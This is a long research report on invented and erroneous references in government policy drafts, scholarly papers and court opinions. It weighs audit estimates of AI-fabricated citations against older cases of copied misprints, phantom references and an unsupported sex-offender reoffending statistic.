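South Africa's AI policy is less clear-cut. The first 24 footnotes mostly support definitions of terms such as "machine learning", and none cites the three disowned articles or the four similar ones. But Schutters (2026), in *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy after hallucination revelations*, reports that the false sources affected three of the policy's six pillars, including responsible governance. The article's main example is a 2024 work by "Müller Schmidt" that supposedly justified the rules for high-risk AI. No such work appears in the draft's reference list, so the claim needs better evidence.

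A second test is to compare the document with earlier versions. The draft AI policy built on a framework the government issued in August 2024. In *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* (2026), the law firm Fasken expects the policy's direction to change little because that framework still stands. If a proposal was already in the framework, an article added in 2026 cannot have inspired it. Dated drafts would show more precisely whether the reference or the sentence it supports came first.

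The kind of statement a reference supports also matters. A government can decide it wants an AI ethics board without citing anyone, but a claim about how many children take a certain drug, or whether a staffing scheme saves money, needs evidence. This makes the American and Canadian reports harder to defend. The US commission cited a nonexistent article for its claim that doctors overprescribe steroids to children with asthma, and the Newfoundland plan cited invented papers for claims about cost-effectiveness. These claims may be true, but the evidence given was no reason for readers to believe them.

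Rudge noticed that Deloitte's corrections replaced single false references with several real ones. He inferred that the original claims had not come from any particular source. If they had, the writer could usually name that source instead of having to search for works that roughly fit the claim. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because a firm under public scrutiny might add extra sources to be safe.

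By these tests, the false references in South Africa's immigration paper were probably decoration. Those in the country's AI policy may have been too, though the evidence is weaker. That is only a partial defence, because if a department can remove two-thirds of its references without changing a word of the policy, the list was never evidence for it, and publishing the list misled readers about how much research lay behind the proposals.

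Real references can also be decorative. The draft AI policy cites a paper about classifying heart ultrasound images for its definition of supervised learning, and one about predicting electricity use for its definition of machine learning. But it has no footnote for its forecast that AI will add about $19.9 trillion to the world economy by 2030. Readers need a source for the forecast more than for the definitions, so the drafters seem to have put references where they were easy to find.

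*Credibility, Legitimacy and South Africa’s AI Policy Moment* (racheladamsward, 2026) reasonably argues that the false references may damage the policy's credibility but should not call its legitimacy into question. Cabinet has the authority to propose AI rules even if its officials get the references wrong, and much of a policy properly comes from consultation and political choice. But a government that relies on this defence should describe its policy as a political choice and not claim that it came from research the government never did.

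### Have invented sources reached laws and regulations?

Few known cases involve binding law. The two South African documents come close, though neither was a law. A white paper sets out what a government intends to legislate, and the draft AI policy was meant as a basis for future regulation.

In 2024, Alaska's education commissioner, Deena Bishop, used AI while drafting a resolution to restrict mobile phones in schools, which the state education board later adopted. The Alaska Beacon reported that four of the draft's six citations referred to studies that did not exist. Bishop said she had sent the board corrected citations before the vote, but the Beacon found remnants of the errors in the corrected version. The resolution urged a policy and did not itself ban phones.

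The number is small partly because statutes rarely cite research. The citations appear instead in related documents, such as impact assessments, consultants' reports and comments from companies and campaigners. An official may summarise a comment in the reasons for a new rule and leave out its reference list. A claim based on an invented study could then remain in the official reasons without the citation that would have exposed it.

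Hardly anyone looks for false citations in regulations. Judges write decisions about the ones they find, but governments don't routinely record theirs. The lack of known cases in regulation is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

South Africa's home affairs department hired a law firm to review every policy document it has produced since 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the department publishes the number of documents reviewed and the number with false references, readers will be able to calculate a rate for the whole department. News reports can't provide that rate because they leave out documents that journalists didn't check.

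## How many invented references survive scholarly review?

Researchers have much better figures for scientific papers than for policy documents. In the largest audit so far, from May 2026, Zhao and colleagues estimated that papers in four archives added 146,932 invented references in 2025.

That total includes only the invented references that got through review. Judging how well review works also requires knowing how many it stopped, and there is much less evidence on that.

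### How the largest audit works

Zhao and colleagues collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dated 2020 to 2025 in four archives. Three of the archives hold preprints: arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mostly social science and law). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds biomedical articles, and the study used only those from peer-reviewed outlets. The team's software looked up each title in two large indexes and, if it found nothing, in Google Scholar. During this process, a language model removed references to news articles, reports and other non-academic sources.

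A title that matches nothing may still be real, either because the software misread it or because the indexes don't cover it. The share of unmatched titles had been fairly stable before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so the researchers used it as a baseline for these ordinary failures and counted only the later excess as invented. If 0.1% of titles went unmatched before the release and 0.4% do now, they would estimate that 0.3% of references are invented.

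| Archive | Papers examined | Estimated share of references invented, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 0.39% |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 0.21% |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central (random 10% sample) | 374,807 | 0.27% |

The method assumes that ordinary failures have not become more common. They might have, for instance if indexes are slow to list the newest papers. *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, describes a check. Eight students searched the web for 100 unmatched references from each of the four archives, and the share they judged non-existent was consistent with the estimate for every archive. Samples of 100 are too small to reveal a slight bias but would probably have revealed a large one.

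The annual total is less certain than the monthly rates. The data stopped in August 2025, so the researchers extended the growth curve to December. The total may also count some references twice, once in a preprint and again in its journal version. But the audit tested only titles, so a real title with invented authors counted as genuine. It also left out the 18.2% of references that had no title to test.

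The rise was steepest from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT appeared. Rates were higher in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing, and the same was true of individual papers. AI is therefore the likely main cause of the increase, though this evidence cannot show where any particular reference came from.

### What the two survival figures measure

Zhao and colleagues also estimated that 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv pass its moderation. As mentioned earlier, they estimated that 85.3% of the invented references in bioRxiv preprints remain in the published articles.

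ArXiv's moderators screen for unsuitable submissions but do not peer-review them. They often judge from the title and abstract, with help from software that flags odd features such as an unusual bibliography. The researchers had access to 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were invented, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Moderation therefore removes some invented references, mostly as a by-product of rejecting manuscripts for other reasons. Most invented references are still in accepted manuscripts, because there are far more of those.

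The bioRxiv figure covers only a minority of the preprints with unmatched references. The researchers found 9,245 preprints with at least one such reference. Journals or conferences had published 3,992 of them by December 2025, and 2,241 of those were in the part of PubMed Central that the researchers could use. More than half of the 9,245 remained unpublished. Some were probably still under review, and journals may have rejected others because of their references. The 85.3% therefore measures how often false references remain in papers that journals accept, not how often journals reject papers that contain them.

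Multiplying the two figures gives 67%, but this is not an overall survival rate, because no group of references went through both steps. The archives cover different fields. One figure covers references in manuscripts that moderators let through, and the other covers references left after revision in papers that journals accepted. Neither figure measures the journal's decision to accept or reject, which comes between those two steps. Measuring an overall rate would require following the same submissions from first screening to publication, including the rejected ones.

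A journal's standing seems to matter little except at the extremes. In PubMed Central, the 10% of journals whose papers are cited most had markedly fewer invented references, and the least-cited 10% had markedly more. Zhao and colleagues found no consistent trend among the journals in between.

### Two smaller counts

*Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), reported far fewer cases. An audit of 2.47 million papers that entered PubMed Central's open-access collection between January 2023 and mid-February 2026 found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

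The audit checked only references that carried a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed assigns to each article it lists. Software compared each reference with the PubMed record for that number. If they differed in more than formatting, it searched for the title in four databases. It classified the reference as an error if the title turned up and as a fabrication if it didn't. Three people reviewed 500 results and found the system right 91% of the time, so perhaps 360 of the 4,046 references flagged as fabrications are false alarms. The researchers did not measure how many fabrications the system missed.

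The *Lancet* audit found at least one fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers from 2023, one in 458 from 2025 and one in 277 from early 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) adds that 2,564 of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, and that the rate was 57% higher for review articles than for other papers. Topaz and colleagues are cautious about the cause. Besides AI, they mention paper mills, which sell low-quality or fraudulent manuscripts, and changes in which journals the collection includes. In one surgical journal, two authors published 11 papers containing a total of 15 fabricated references.

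*Nature*'s news team looked beyond biomedicine. Naddaf and Quill report that it worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software, on a random sample of more than 4,000 publications from 2025. The sample came in equal numbers from five large publishers. The software ranked the publications by risk, and journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand:

- 65 had at least one reference to a work that did not seem to exist.
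- 22 had references that all led to real works.
- 13 were unclear, often because they cited regional journals in other languages.

That is about 1.6% of the sample. At the same rate, more than 110,000 of the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025 would contain an invalid reference. This extrapolation is rough, since five big publishers do not represent all of scholarship. The 1.6% is probably too low even for the sample, because the software flagged a few hundred more publications as carrying some risk and nobody checked those by hand.

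### Why do two audits of PubMed Central disagree?

Zhao and Topaz both examined PubMed Central, but Zhao estimates 8,140 invented references for August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz found in more than three years. Part of the gap arises because Topaz's total includes 2023, when fabrications were rare, so a fair comparison needs rates from about the same time.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
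|---|---|---|
| Period | August 2025 | October–December 2025 |
| References per paper | About 51 | About 51, of which about 39 checked |
| Invented references per 10,000 papers | About 1,390 | 51.3 |

The first figure in the bottom row, about 0.14 invented references per paper, is Zhao's rate of 0.27% multiplied by 51 references per paper. It is 27 times the figure that Topaz and colleagues report directly. The real gap may be slightly smaller, because the 0.27% applies only to academic references with titles. Using Topaz's average for the whole period, about 16 per 10,000 papers, would have made the ratio about three times as large, at 85.

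The two audits' definitions explain less than one might expect. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the audits side by side, and both essentially define a fabricated reference as one whose title matches no known work. But Topaz had to identify each fabricated reference individually, while Zhao estimated a total without deciding which unmatched references were false. Topaz's filters removed doubtful cases, some of which may have been fabrications.

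The matching method probably matters most. An invented article has no PubMed record, so any PubMed identifier attached to it must belong to another article. Topaz and colleagues excluded the 23% of references that had no identifier. They describe these as mainly websites, books and reports that PubMed does not list, but invented articles without an identifier would also have been excluded. If such articles made up about 1.2% of the excluded references, they would account for nearly all of Zhao's estimate. That share seems plausible, and checking a few thousand of the excluded references from late 2025 would test it.

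Missing identifiers may not be the whole explanation. In the experiment by Linardon and colleagues, more than half of the fabricated references had a working DOI for an unrelated article. If published fabrications kept such identifiers, and publishers' systems turned them into PubMed numbers, Topaz's method should have detected a similar share of those fabrications. Either many lose their identifiers before publication or the filters removed many of them.

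Zhao's estimate is probably closer to the true total. *Nature*'s minimum of 1.6% of publications is about seven times Topaz's paper-level rate for 2025, although it covers all fields. It is nearer to Zhao's results, in which the share of papers with an invented reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the archive. Topaz's audit is better evidence that particular published references are false. The two audits used quite different methods and both found a steep rise from mid-2024, so it is more certain that invented references are increasing than how common they are.

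Neither audit provides much evidence about the latest AI tools. CIDRAP reports that Topaz and colleagues put the usual delay between submission and publication at 100 to 200 days. Many papers published in early 2026 were therefore written with the tools of mid-2025.

### What did the conference audits find?

Computer-science conferences publish their papers in large batches, which makes the papers easier to audit. *HalluCitation Matters* examined 17,842 papers from three language-technology conferences and found invented references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At EMNLP 2025, most of the affected papers were in the main programme or its companion volume, so the problem was not confined to workshops.

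Xu and colleagues examined 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. Their software flagged 2,530 references, and research assistants confirmed that 739 of them, in 604 papers, were invalid. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) studied four conferences and found much higher rates at two of them, the AI conference NeurIPS and the security conference USENIX Security. The computing-education audit, *Testing Our Foundations*, found only 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers, but the number at the field's main US symposium rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

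| Audit | Conferences and year | What puts a paper on the list | Share of papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HalluCitation Matters* | Three language-technology conferences, 2025 | One reference that is untraceable or has at least two key details wrong | 2.59% |
| Xu and colleagues | Eight AI and security conferences, 2025 | One reference whose title is wrong or untraceable | 1.61% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | Two references to non-existent works or with largely wrong author lists | About 5% |
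| *Testing Our Foundations* | SIGCSE Technical Symposium, 2026 | One reference with demonstrably invented details | 2.3% |

The audits looked for different things, so these percentages can't be used to rank conferences. *HalluCitation Matters* mainly checked references that mentioned arXiv or a language-technology conference, so it would have missed many invented journal articles. Xu and colleagues counted some human mistakes as well as fabrications. Their rate already averaged 0.89% in 2020–2024, which includes years before ChatGPT, so the increase of about 0.7 percentage points in 2025 is better evidence of AI's effect than the full 1.61%.

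The estimates differ most for USENIX Security. The conference published 438 papers in 2025, so one in 20 would be about 22 papers, each with at least two false references. Xu and colleagues found only 11 affected USENIX papers in all six years, even though they counted papers with just one invalid reference.

A likely reason is that Xu's software compared only titles, while Russinovich and colleagues also counted references with a real title but substantially wrong authors. In the computing-education audit, 17 of the 30 hallucinated references had a real title and at least some invented authors. All 17 would have passed a title check. Models are prone to this mistake, as the tests of references from memory showed.

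But author errors are also easy to overcount. The computing-education researchers started with 464 suspicious references and kept only 30 after checking them by hand. Many of the others had merely left out some authors. Badalova and Mayr tested RefChecker, the software that Russinovich and colleagues built, and it flagged 36 of 71 genuine references as problematic. The audit's stricter definition should exclude many such cases, but one in 20 still needs confirmation. Errors in automatic detection can badly distort an estimate. A re-audit by İlter cut one from 17% to 0.14%.

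### Why do reviewers miss them?

In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 76.7% of the 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake reference in a submission. Even if the 30 were a random sample, the true share who do not check thoroughly could be anywhere from about 59% to 88%. The sample was not random, since the researchers recruited through social media and by emailing authors and programme-committee members. People who answer a survey about citations may also care more about them than most reviewers do.

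Checking also takes a lot of work for each fake found. At Zhao's rate for PubMed Central, a reviewer would have to look up about 370 references, the lists of roughly seven papers, to find one fake. Sixteen research assistants needed about a month to sort the 2,530 references that Xu's software flagged, and 71% turned out to be real works or non-academic sources such as websites. A volunteer reviewer with a few hours for a paper would reasonably spend them on its methods.

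Instructing reviewers to look for invented references does not seem to be enough. *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, quotes the NeurIPS board as saying that the conference told its reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations. Some still got through that year, including those in the sample of 53 papers described earlier.

Low numbers do not excuse every failure to catch fabricated references. Topaz and colleagues found a 2025 paper on a surgical technique in which 18 of 30 checked references were fabricated. Each fake suited the paper's narrow subject and named real urologists. A reviewer who checked three of those 30 references at random would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one fake. Such a spot check would do little for the typical affected paper, which has one or two fabricated references among dozens of real ones, but it could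 catch the worst cases with minimal effort.

Reviewers who become suspicious may not tell anyone. Xu and colleagues found that 44.4% of respondents would either check privately or ignore the problem. The editor would then never learn of it, even if the reviewer had checked.

Co-authors might catch some of what reviewers miss. Zhao and colleagues found the highest rates of invented references in papers by one author or a small team. Senior authors on affected papers also had 62.1% fewer earlier publications than those on comparable papers on arXiv, and 27.4% fewer in PubMed Central. Newer researchers know the literature less well and may be more likely to use AI, so the benefit of a larger team is hard to separate from the effect of experience.

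### How many do publishers catch before publication?

Audits of published papers miss the fake references that editors catch before publication, and several publishers and conferences say they catch many. Alison Johnston, who co-edits the *Review of International Political Economy*, told *Nature* that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She uses plagiarism software to find references that don't match published bibliographies, or match them only partly, then checks those by hand.

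The publisher Frontiers flags possible reference problems in about 5% of manuscripts, though some prove harmless. The AI conference ICLR has been rejecting papers without full review if they contain hallucinated references. A company screened more than 700,000 references in submissions to ICLR's 2026 meeting and picked out 9,000 for manual checks. About 1,000 manuscripts contained flagged references, but the organisers would not say how many they rejected.

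Conference staff can also catch invented references that reviewers miss. ACL, the leading language-technology conference, says its reviewers found many non-existent references in 2026 and that it rejected those submissions. In its final checks, it then found more than 100 accepted papers that still cited non-existent works. *HalluCitation Matters* had counted 86 affected papers in the proceedings of the previous year's meeting, including workshops. A check of the final version seems worth adding even after conscientious review.

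The broadest evidence comes from Grounded AI. Its chief executive, Joe Shockman, told *Nature* that the company's software flags about ten times as many problematic references in submissions to publishers as in published work. He infers that publishers catch a large proportion of them. He may be right, but the company sells the software, the submissions came from pilot projects that may not be typical, and a flag does not confirm that a reference is fabricated. Journals also reject many manuscripts, along with any false references in them, for unrelated reasons.

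Screening for fabricated references varies between publishers. IOP Publishing already screens submissions to all the journals it owns, while a PLOS representative told Retraction Watch that PLOS was still exploring options for screening references across all its journals (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*). Fabricated references are rarely corrected after publication. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the *Lancet* audit.

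Journals could be fairly good at rejecting manuscripts with invented references and still match Zhao's 85.3%, if they are poor at cleaning up the manuscripts they accept. Suppose authors send journals 100 invented references, 90 of them in manuscripts that the journals reject. If revision removes one or two of the other ten, about 85% of the invented references in accepted manuscripts survive, but only eight or nine of the original 100 reach print.

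A rejected paper can still be published elsewhere with its invented references. Johnston does not let authors resubmit a paper to her journal if it had a hallucinated reference, but they can still try a journal that checks less. A journal could therefore stop nearly every invented reference it receives while many of them still appear in other journals.

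## How did false references spread before AI?

Long before language models, scholars cited works they had not opened. F. J. Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, warned that the sources in medical papers may be "misquoted, inapplicable, unreliable and occasionally even imaginary". *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) traces decades of research on citation errors back to that remark. Those studies help to separate the habits that let false references spread from what AI has added.

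### Repeated misprints

If one author types a wrong page number in a reference and dozens of later authors give the same wrong number, most of them probably copied it from someone else's reference list. Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!* (2003), used repeated errors like this to estimate how many authors consult the papers they cite.

Their main example was a famous 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. It had about 4,300 citations, of which 196 contained a misprint. There were only 45 different misprints, and the most common one, a wrong page number, appeared 78 times. Suppose that the first author to make each misprint was working from the original paper and that everyone who repeated it had copied. Then 45 of the 196 authors used the original and 151 did not. With D for the number of distinct misprints, T for the total and R for the share of authors who used the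 original:

R ≈ D / T = 45 / 196 ≈ 0.23

The assumption about the first author is the weak point, because people also mistype references while copying them. *Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011) reaches the same figure without that assumption. On average, authors copied each misprint 151 / 45 ≈ 3.4 times. Someone who copies a reference does not know whether it contains a misprint, so authors should copy correct references just as often. Each reference taken from the original paper would then have about 3.4 copies, and the originals would make up 1 / (1 + 3.4), or about 23%, of the total.

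Copiers also introduce new misprints, which make some copied citations look original. Correcting for this multiplies the ratio by (N − T) / (N − D), where N is the number of citations, and lowers it to 22%. Both calculations assume that the share of citations with misprints has reached its long-run level. That share starts at zero and takes a long time to settle, and accounting for this lowers the estimate further.

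| What the calculation allows for | Estimated share who used the original |
|---|---|
| Simple ratio | 23% |
| New misprints made while copying | 22% |
| New misprints, and a share of misprints that is still rising | 17% |
| Simple ratio, with repeats by overlapping groups of authors counted once | 29% |

Simkin and Roychowdhury's follow-up, *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, covered 12 well-known physics papers. The simple ratio ranged from 12% to 58% and averaged 27%. They concluded that authors copy 70% to 90% of citations from other papers' reference lists.

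Chance alone is unlikely to explain why so many authors made the same misprint. The 2003 paper put the odds of two authors doing so at 1 in 10,000 for a four-digit page number, which is too low because only 36 numbers differ from a given one by a single digit. The follow-up used a better figure, based on the more than 50 likely slips in a typical reference, such as a wrong, missing or swapped digit. If each slip had a 1 in 50 chance, the most common misprint should have appeared about four times among the 196 misprints, but it appeared 78 times. Some apparent misprints were errors in the citation database, since 16 of the 88 that the researchers checked were correct in the citing articles.

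A more serious objection is that someone who copied a reference might still have read the paper years earlier and copied the details to save time. Simkin and Roychowdhury replied that, before the internet, copying from a list took about as much effort as copying from the paper itself, and that anyone who looked the paper up with a wrong page number would probably have noticed the mistake. These arguments are reasonable, but the two researchers admit that they cannot prove the point. They also count as a "reader" anyone who took the reference from the original or from a trusted database. Their method therefore estimates how many authors checked the reference, and some of those may not have read any of the paper. That figure is more useful for studying invented references, because looking for the work would be enough to expose them.

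The low percentages apply to very famous papers, which authors see in many reference lists. More of the people who cite an obscure paper must have found it directly. When Simkin and Roychowdhury allowed for this, their estimate for papers in one physics journal rose to about 33%. The data are also from 2002 and 2003, and many authors now import references from databases, which probably reduces typing errors but does not require them to open the paper.

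### The phantom reference

A reference can gather citations even if the work it names does not exist. Pieter Kroonenberg, a retired Dutch statistics professor, was reading an Elsevier journal's instructions for authors when he noticed a reference to "The art of writing a scientific article", by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton. A former colleague of his was called Van de Geer, so he tried to find the article. Elsevier had made up the reference to show authors how to format one.

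*The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) reports that 398 publications in Web of Science, a large citation index, cited the phantom reference. Nearly 90% were conference papers, and almost two thirds of those were in Procedia, a series of conference proceedings published by Elsevier. Most of the authors came from countries such as China, Malaysia, Turkey and Iran, and the conferences mainly attracted inexperienced researchers. Indexing in Web of Science was a selling point, since many universities count only publications listed there or in a rival index.

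Harzing found the likely explanation on a conference website. Authors wrote their papers by typing over a template that included the Van der Geer reference as an example, and some forgot to delete it. Fewer than 0.5% of the nearly 85,000 Procedia papers contained the phantom reference, but that was enough to give it more citations than most real articles receive.

Leftover text does not explain every citation, though. Harzing looked at the 20 most-cited papers that cited the phantom and could open 12 of them. Three listed it without citing it in the text, and one did not contain it at all, despite the index entry. The other eight used it to support claims that had nothing to do with writing articles. Two years later, after newspapers in several countries had covered the story, Harzing (2019) found in *The phantom reference strikes again* that the total had passed 500. Of the 11 recent journal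 articles she could read, eight cited it for an unrelated claim.

She guesses that numbered references hid the mistake, perhaps in combination with a bug in the typesetting software. In six of those eight articles, the phantom reference was first in the list. If the authors had already numbered the citations in their text, a leftover example at the top would have pushed every real reference down one place. Anyone could test this by checking whether all the later numbers in those articles are also off by one.

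These authors could all have got the phantom from the same template without copying from each other. The wrong AugMix title probably spread in a similar way, through a faulty "cite" button. But counting identical errors would make the phantom look like one mistake copied hundreds of times, which would suggest that nearly everyone had taken it from an earlier paper. The misprint method cannot distinguish a chain of copying from a shared source, and a popular language model is another possible shared source.

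### Real works that do not support the claim

Researchers have studied misattributed sources in medicine since the 1980s. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) pooled 46 studies that together compared about 32,000 quotations with their sources. A quotation here means any claim with a reference, whether or not it repeats the source's words. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations contained errors and that 8.0% contained major errors, which usually means that the source did not support the claim at all.

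One early study found a major error in papers that made strong claims about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. It also found a minor error in a reference to "42 patients" when the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, so AI can have had almost no part in these errors. The error rate did not improve over that time. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, an earlier analysis by the same pair (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), found a total error rate of 25.4%, but the 2025 figure is lower mainly because the method changed. Many of the studies had counted references, although authors often cite the same reference more than once. The 2025 analysis therefore estimated the number of quotations in those studies, and the same adjustment lowers the 2015 result to 17.0%. The exact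 percentage is very uncertain, because results vary so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%.

Even so, misattribution is more common than invented references. The rate of major quotation errors is about 30 times Zhao and colleagues' estimate for invented references in PubMed Central, although the first rate is per use of a reference and the second is per reference.

Some of these errors also pass from one paper to the next. In 5.3% of quotations, the author had cited a review or similar work for a finding that came from somewhere else. If the review has the finding wrong, so will everyone who relies on it. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe a small study by Hoerman and Nowicke of a passage by the writer Ortega that two sociologists had misquoted in three places. Seven later papers cited the sociologists and quoted the passage, and six of them repeated all three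 mistakes.

### Retracted research in policy documents

When a journal retracts an article, it publishes a notice warning readers not to rely on it. An author who looks up the article again before citing it should see the warning. *The Spread of Retracted Research into Policy Literature* (Malkov, Yaqub and Siepel, 2023) found that policy documents had cited 2.3% of retracted research, about the same as some estimates for research in general. Positive citations were twice as common as negative ones, and many came after the retraction. The most likely explanation for these later citations is that the writers took the reference from an old file or another document and never looked it up again.

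In medicine, bad evidence has passed from retracted clinical trials into systematic reviews, and from there into guidelines. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, started with 1,330 retracted trials. They found 847 systematic reviews that had combined data from these trials with data from others, and recalculated 3,902 of the reviews' analyses without the retracted trials. The estimated effect of the treatment changed direction in 8.4% of them, and the result gained or lost statistical significance in 16.0%. The retracted trials had distorted the conclusions of 68 reviews that were used as evidence in 157 guideline documents. Some reviewers may have finished their work before the trials were retracted, and the figures do not show how many guidelines would have given different advice.

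An invented paper would be harder to spread that way, because a reviewer needs a trial's results to include it in a combined analysis, and a nonexistent paper has none unless an AI tool invents those too. A policy writer who only wants support for a sentence needs only the reference. Invented sources are therefore more likely to spread through background sections and general claims than through pooled data.

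### "Frightening and high"

The US Supreme Court helped to spread the claim that most sex offenders commit new offences after release, a statistic with no data behind it. Ellman and Ellman (2015) traced the claim in *Frightening and High*.

| Date | Document | Claim | Source given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Article in *Psychology Today*, a popular magazine | As many as 80% of untreated sex offenders reoffend | None |
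| 1988 | Guide for people who treat sex offenders in prison, published by the Justice Department | Same figure | The magazine article |
| By 2002 | US government's brief in *McKune v. Lile* | Same figure | The guide |
| 2002 | Supreme Court opinion in *McKune v. Lile* | Estimates for untreated offenders go as high as 80%, a "frightening and high" risk | The guide |
| 2003 | Supreme Court opinion in *Smith v. Doe* | The risk posed by sex offenders is "frightening and high" | *McKune* |
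| By 2015 | 91 judicial opinions | "Frightening and high" | Often *Smith* |

The magazine article's main author was a counsellor who ran a treatment programme in an Oregon prison. He contrasted the 80% figure with the lower rate he claimed for men who completed his programme, and gave no evidence for either. The guide's preface warned that its contents did not necessarily represent the Justice Department's views, but the Supreme Court named the department in its citation and left out the warning.

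The claim also grew broader. The magazine's figure was for untreated offenders, but in *Smith* the Court applied the phrase to sex offenders in general. One of the two men in that case had completed a two-year treatment programme. Later, Iowa's highest court wrote that "numerous authorities" had acknowledged the risk, but it cited only *Smith*. Courts used the claim to uphold laws that restrict where registered sex offenders can live, in some cases for decades after their release.

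Ellman and Ellman compare the 80% figure with a 2014 analysis of 21 studies that followed nearly 8,000 offenders. About 20% of those rated high-risk on release committed a new sex offence within five years, and 32% did so within 15. About 5% of those rated low-risk did so within 15 years. These studies counted only offences that led to a charge or conviction, so the real rates must be higher, but that is not evidence for the 80% figure.

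Every document in this chain exists, and checking whether an early source supported the claim would not have exposed the problem, because both the guide and the magazine contain the figure. Someone had to follow the references all the way back to discover that there was no data. The claim persisted even after that. *Dubious Data Belies Supreme Court’s Stance on Repeat Sex Offenders*, a 2017 New York Times column, reports that a lawyer defending a North Carolina law told the Supreme Court that it had itself "recognized" the high rate of reoffending, so he could cite the Court instead of a study.

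### What has AI changed?

Before language models, people already copied references without checking them, review was already weak, and readers already trusted references that came from an official publisher. AI has mainly increased the supply of false references. Elsevier's example was a single invented article that spread because of an unusual accident, whereas a language model can invent a new one for every request. This fits the steep rise that the audits found. The number of invented references before ChatGPT is harder to estimate, because Zhao and colleagues' baseline of unmatched titles would include any that people had made up.

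AI-invented references are also much more plausible. A guide to writing articles looks out of place in a chemistry paper, so anyone who read the title could have caught that phantom reference. A misprinted page number is harder to notice, but a reader can usually still find the real work by its authors and title. An AI-invented reference usually suits the paper's subject, so its title doesn't look out of place, and the cited work doesn't exist.

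AI has clearly sped up drafting. The 80% figure took 16 years to get from a magazine to the Supreme Court, while a lawyer with a chatbot can now put several invented cases into a brief in an afternoon. The way false references spread after drafting may not have changed as much. Other lawyers were able to start using the false material in the CorMedix opinion within three weeks because court rulings go online at once, as they did before ChatGPT.

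AI may also help old errors survive. Baethge and Jergas warn that tools that depend on the written record may repeat its mistakes. A legal research tool with retrieval could find *Smith v. Doe*, quote "frightening and high" accurately and cite the case correctly, but the lawyer would still have no evidence about how often sex offenders reoffend.

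## Do later documents repeat an invented source once it is public?

Some later documents repeat invented sources, but nobody has measured how many, partly because a language model may give two authors the same invented source. One non-existent article on education policy has dozens of citations, and it is still unclear how many of them were copied from earlier documents.

### A phantom article with 43 citations

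In December 2025 Ben Williamson, an education researcher who edits an academic journal, came across a submission that cited him for "Education governance and datafication", an article he never wrote. He does work on those subjects and has published in the journal listed in the citation. In *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation*, Williamson (2026) describes searching the web for the title and finding a second version of the citation.

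| | In the submission | On the web |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Williamson | Williamson and Piattoeva |
| Year | 2021 | 2022 |
| Journal | *European Educational Research Journal* | *Education and Information Technologies* |
| Volume and pages | 20(3), 279–296 | 27, 3515–3531 |

Williamson has written with Nelli Piattoeva, but they never wrote this article. Tay examined a Google Scholar record with 43 citations for a non-existent work by the same pair, almost certainly this one. Some of the citing papers were dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT came out. If those dates are right, a person probably made the original mistake, perhaps by combining two real works. Tay is not sure of the dates because the papers came from very poor sources. The 2019 date is especially odd because the article was supposedly published in 2021 or 2022, though an earlier variant may have existed.

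Tay also asked the free version of ChatGPT, which can search the web, to find the article. It answered that the article existed, pointing to a page from another journal that cited it. The paid version, which reasons step by step, sometimes recognised the fake after finding a social media post by the supposed authors, but its answers changed with the wording of the question. Tay tried only one reference, but if a tool treats any mention of a work as proof that it exists, a single citing paper is enough to make an invented work look real.

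Search can also expose a fake. *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* (2026), a study of the same phantom article, reports that ChatGPT called a reference real when it could not search, but identified it as non-existent when it could search. But the paid version in Tay's test succeeded because the supposed authors had already complained in public. Most invented references probably have no such complaint online.

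### How an invented work gets its own record

Tay explains that a citation index collects scholarly works, extracts their references, tries to match each reference to a work in the index, and counts the matches as citations. Matching is the hard part, because authors misspell names, abbreviate journal titles and leave out details.

When Google Scholar can't match a reference to a document, it may create a citation-only record from the details in the citing papers. The record has a citation count but no abstract and usually no link to a text. Tay's blog posts have such records because scholars have cited them. Tay suspects that Google Scholar creates a record only after several papers have cited the work. If so, a record for an invented article would show that more than one paper cites it.

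Google Scholar blocks most automated access, so AI tools usually cannot read these records directly. But library search systems and reference managers can pass the details on. Some publishing platforms add a library link to every reference, and a reader who clicks on one may reach a catalogue page with an option to order a work that does not exist.

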